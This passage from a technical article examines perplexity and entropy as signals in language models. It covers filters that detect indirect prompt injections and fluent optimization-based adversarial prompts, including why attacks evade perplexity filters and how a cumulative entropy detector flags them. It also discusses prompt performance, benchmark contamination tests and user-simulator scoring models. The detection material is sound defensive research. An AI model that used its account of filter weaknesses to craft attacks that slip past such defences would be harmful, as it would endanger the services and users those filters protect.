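Benign prompts can have high perplexity too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. It also notes that a filter based on the serving model may add little computation, because the model already processes the prompt. How much it adds depends on the software, since some systems never compute predictions at prompt positions before the last.

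*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tested newer attacks that produce more readable text. It used six chat models, each with its own template, on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. With Llama-2-7B, an attack had a higher perplexity than a benign prompt only 46% of the time, where 50% is chance. This result shows that perplexity fails when normal users write equally unusual text. It doesn't measure how a perplexity filter would perform on ordinary traffic, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose benign prompts with perplexities similar to those of the fluent attacks.

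Their own detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before it reads the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})\log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Fluent attacks tend to raise entropy over a long stretch, even when each chosen token is fairly likely. The detector subtracts the median entropy on the system prompt, divides by a measure of spread to get a standardised value $Z_t$, and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

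$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

If the standardised values are 1.5, −2, 1, 1 and 1, the running total is 1.5, 0, 1, 2, 3, because it cannot fall below zero. Low values can cancel an isolated high one, but a sustained run of high values raises the total until it crosses the alarm threshold. On Llama-2-7B, attacks ranked above benign prompts 88% of the time, and 79.6% of the alarms occurred inside the added text.

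Masking needn't undermine any of these filters, because a filter only has to separate normal from abnormal prompts. It can do this even if the model predicts all user messages poorly, provided the threshold comes from the same model and template. Another advantage of using the system prompt as the baseline is that fine-tuning normally masks it too. However, the baseline could be misleading if the model has memorised the system prompt, since entropy there would be unusually low.

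### Perplexity as a predictor of performance

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that, among reasonable prompts for a task, those with lower perplexity tended to work better. Their explanation was that models do better with familiar language. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on Llama-family models, with 11 prompts for each case, and found no definitive correlation. The models also could not reliably pick the better prompt when given the best and worst for a case, and the highest score was 58.92%.

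*Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024) found that models scored higher on datasets with lower perplexity. This is compatible with the other 2024 result, which compares prompts within a case rather than whole datasets. Legal contracts may be both harder to predict and harder to answer questions about than encyclopedia articles. This would produce a correlation across datasets even if rewording a question about a contract did not change the model's score.

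For a chat model, the relationship between wordings may be even weaker, because the model doesn't use its predictions of the user's words when it answers. Someone choosing between prompts should therefore compare the answers those prompts produce. Perplexity may still help pick out unfamiliar kinds of text for closer testing.

### Perplexity as a sign of contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data. Low perplexity on the questions may reveal this if they appeared in pretraining, where every token carries loss. When testing for contamination that comes only from masked fine-tuning, perplexity can give both false negatives and false positives.

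Barbero and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from it by reinforcement learning. Many of the training questions were more probable under the trained model, some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, and it sometimes reproduced questions word for word. Reinforcement learning conventionally puts no loss on the question, and the cause of the increase is unknown. For a question of 50 tokens, a millionfold rise is about 0.28 nats per token, which a general shift towards mathematical text might explain even if the model had not memorised the question.

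Supervised fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, as it did on the Tülu 2 prompts, which ordinary masked tuning made *less* probable. A fall in probability therefore doesn't clear a model of contamination, and a rise doesn't prove it. Comparing the benchmark questions with new questions of the same kind helps to remove the general shift:

$$C = \overline{\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}}\Bigg|_{\text{benchmark}} - \;\overline{\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}}\Bigg|_{\text{new}}$$

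The bars denote averages over questions of similar length, and both models should be given the questions in the same format. A clearly positive $C$ suggests that the tuned model has learned something specific to the benchmark. A value near zero is weak evidence that the benchmark is uncontaminated. If supervised fine-tuning is the suspected source of contamination, the evaluator should also score the published answers, because the model would have been trained to predict those tokens.

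Another test is to sample from the marker that opens a user turn. If the model writes out a long benchmark question exactly, it has almost certainly seen that question, though perhaps in pretraining. Looser matching finds more cases. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching missed at least nine in ten of the examples they could extract. But two school mathematics problems can be close in meaning without either being a copy, so a contamination claim needs stricter matching than their study needed. Failing to find a question proves little, because the model may have seen it but not produced it in that sample.

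### Choosing the scoring model

The best argument for using a base model is that it was trained to predict every token and hasn't been tuned for the assistant's role. It may also predict plain text better, as *Order Independence With Finetuning* found for Llama-2-7b. The chat template can put a base model at a disadvantage on user messages, so it should score them in a plain transcript.

A model trained on users' words avoids both the loss mask and the unfamiliar template. Naous and colleagues' user model predicted user messages much better than the base and instruct Llama models did. It was also better at playing a user. On a test of whether simulators ended conversations at the same points as real users, it scored 63.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 1.4. Better assistants weren't consistently better at simulating users. For example, GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o on three of six measures.

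An evaluation's result can depend on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on a set of programming and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the specialised model did. Some of that drop may reflect realistic, less orderly requests. But the specialised model also added demands outside the assigned task far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%), which could make the tasks harder. It was trained on data from ChatGPT users, so scores obtained with it may not apply to a company whose customers write differently.

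A separate scorer is useful for comparing texts because it stays the same when the chat model changes. If the scorers differ, their per-token perplexities may not be comparable. For example, two models could give a message the same total loss of 12 nats but have perplexities of 20.1 and 7.4 because one splits it into four tokens and the other into six. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids this discrepancy.

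The case for scoring with the chat model is strongest when the question is about that model. Scoring with a base model can't uncover a secret that only the chat model learned, and sampling from a user simulator can't show what the chat model would write in the user's role. A contamination test requires the suspect model's probabilities, with the base model's as a comparison.

A filter can score prompts with the chat model it protects or with a different model. The chat model reads the prompt anyway, and some attacks target its predictions directly, which may make them easier or harder to detect with the same model. The Gemini study also tested a filter that used Gemma 2, a smaller open model, to protect Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer can compare a base model with the chat model by running both on the same attacks and on benign traffic from the intended service, including code and mathematics.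 The better scorer catches more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, even if it predicts users' text less well.
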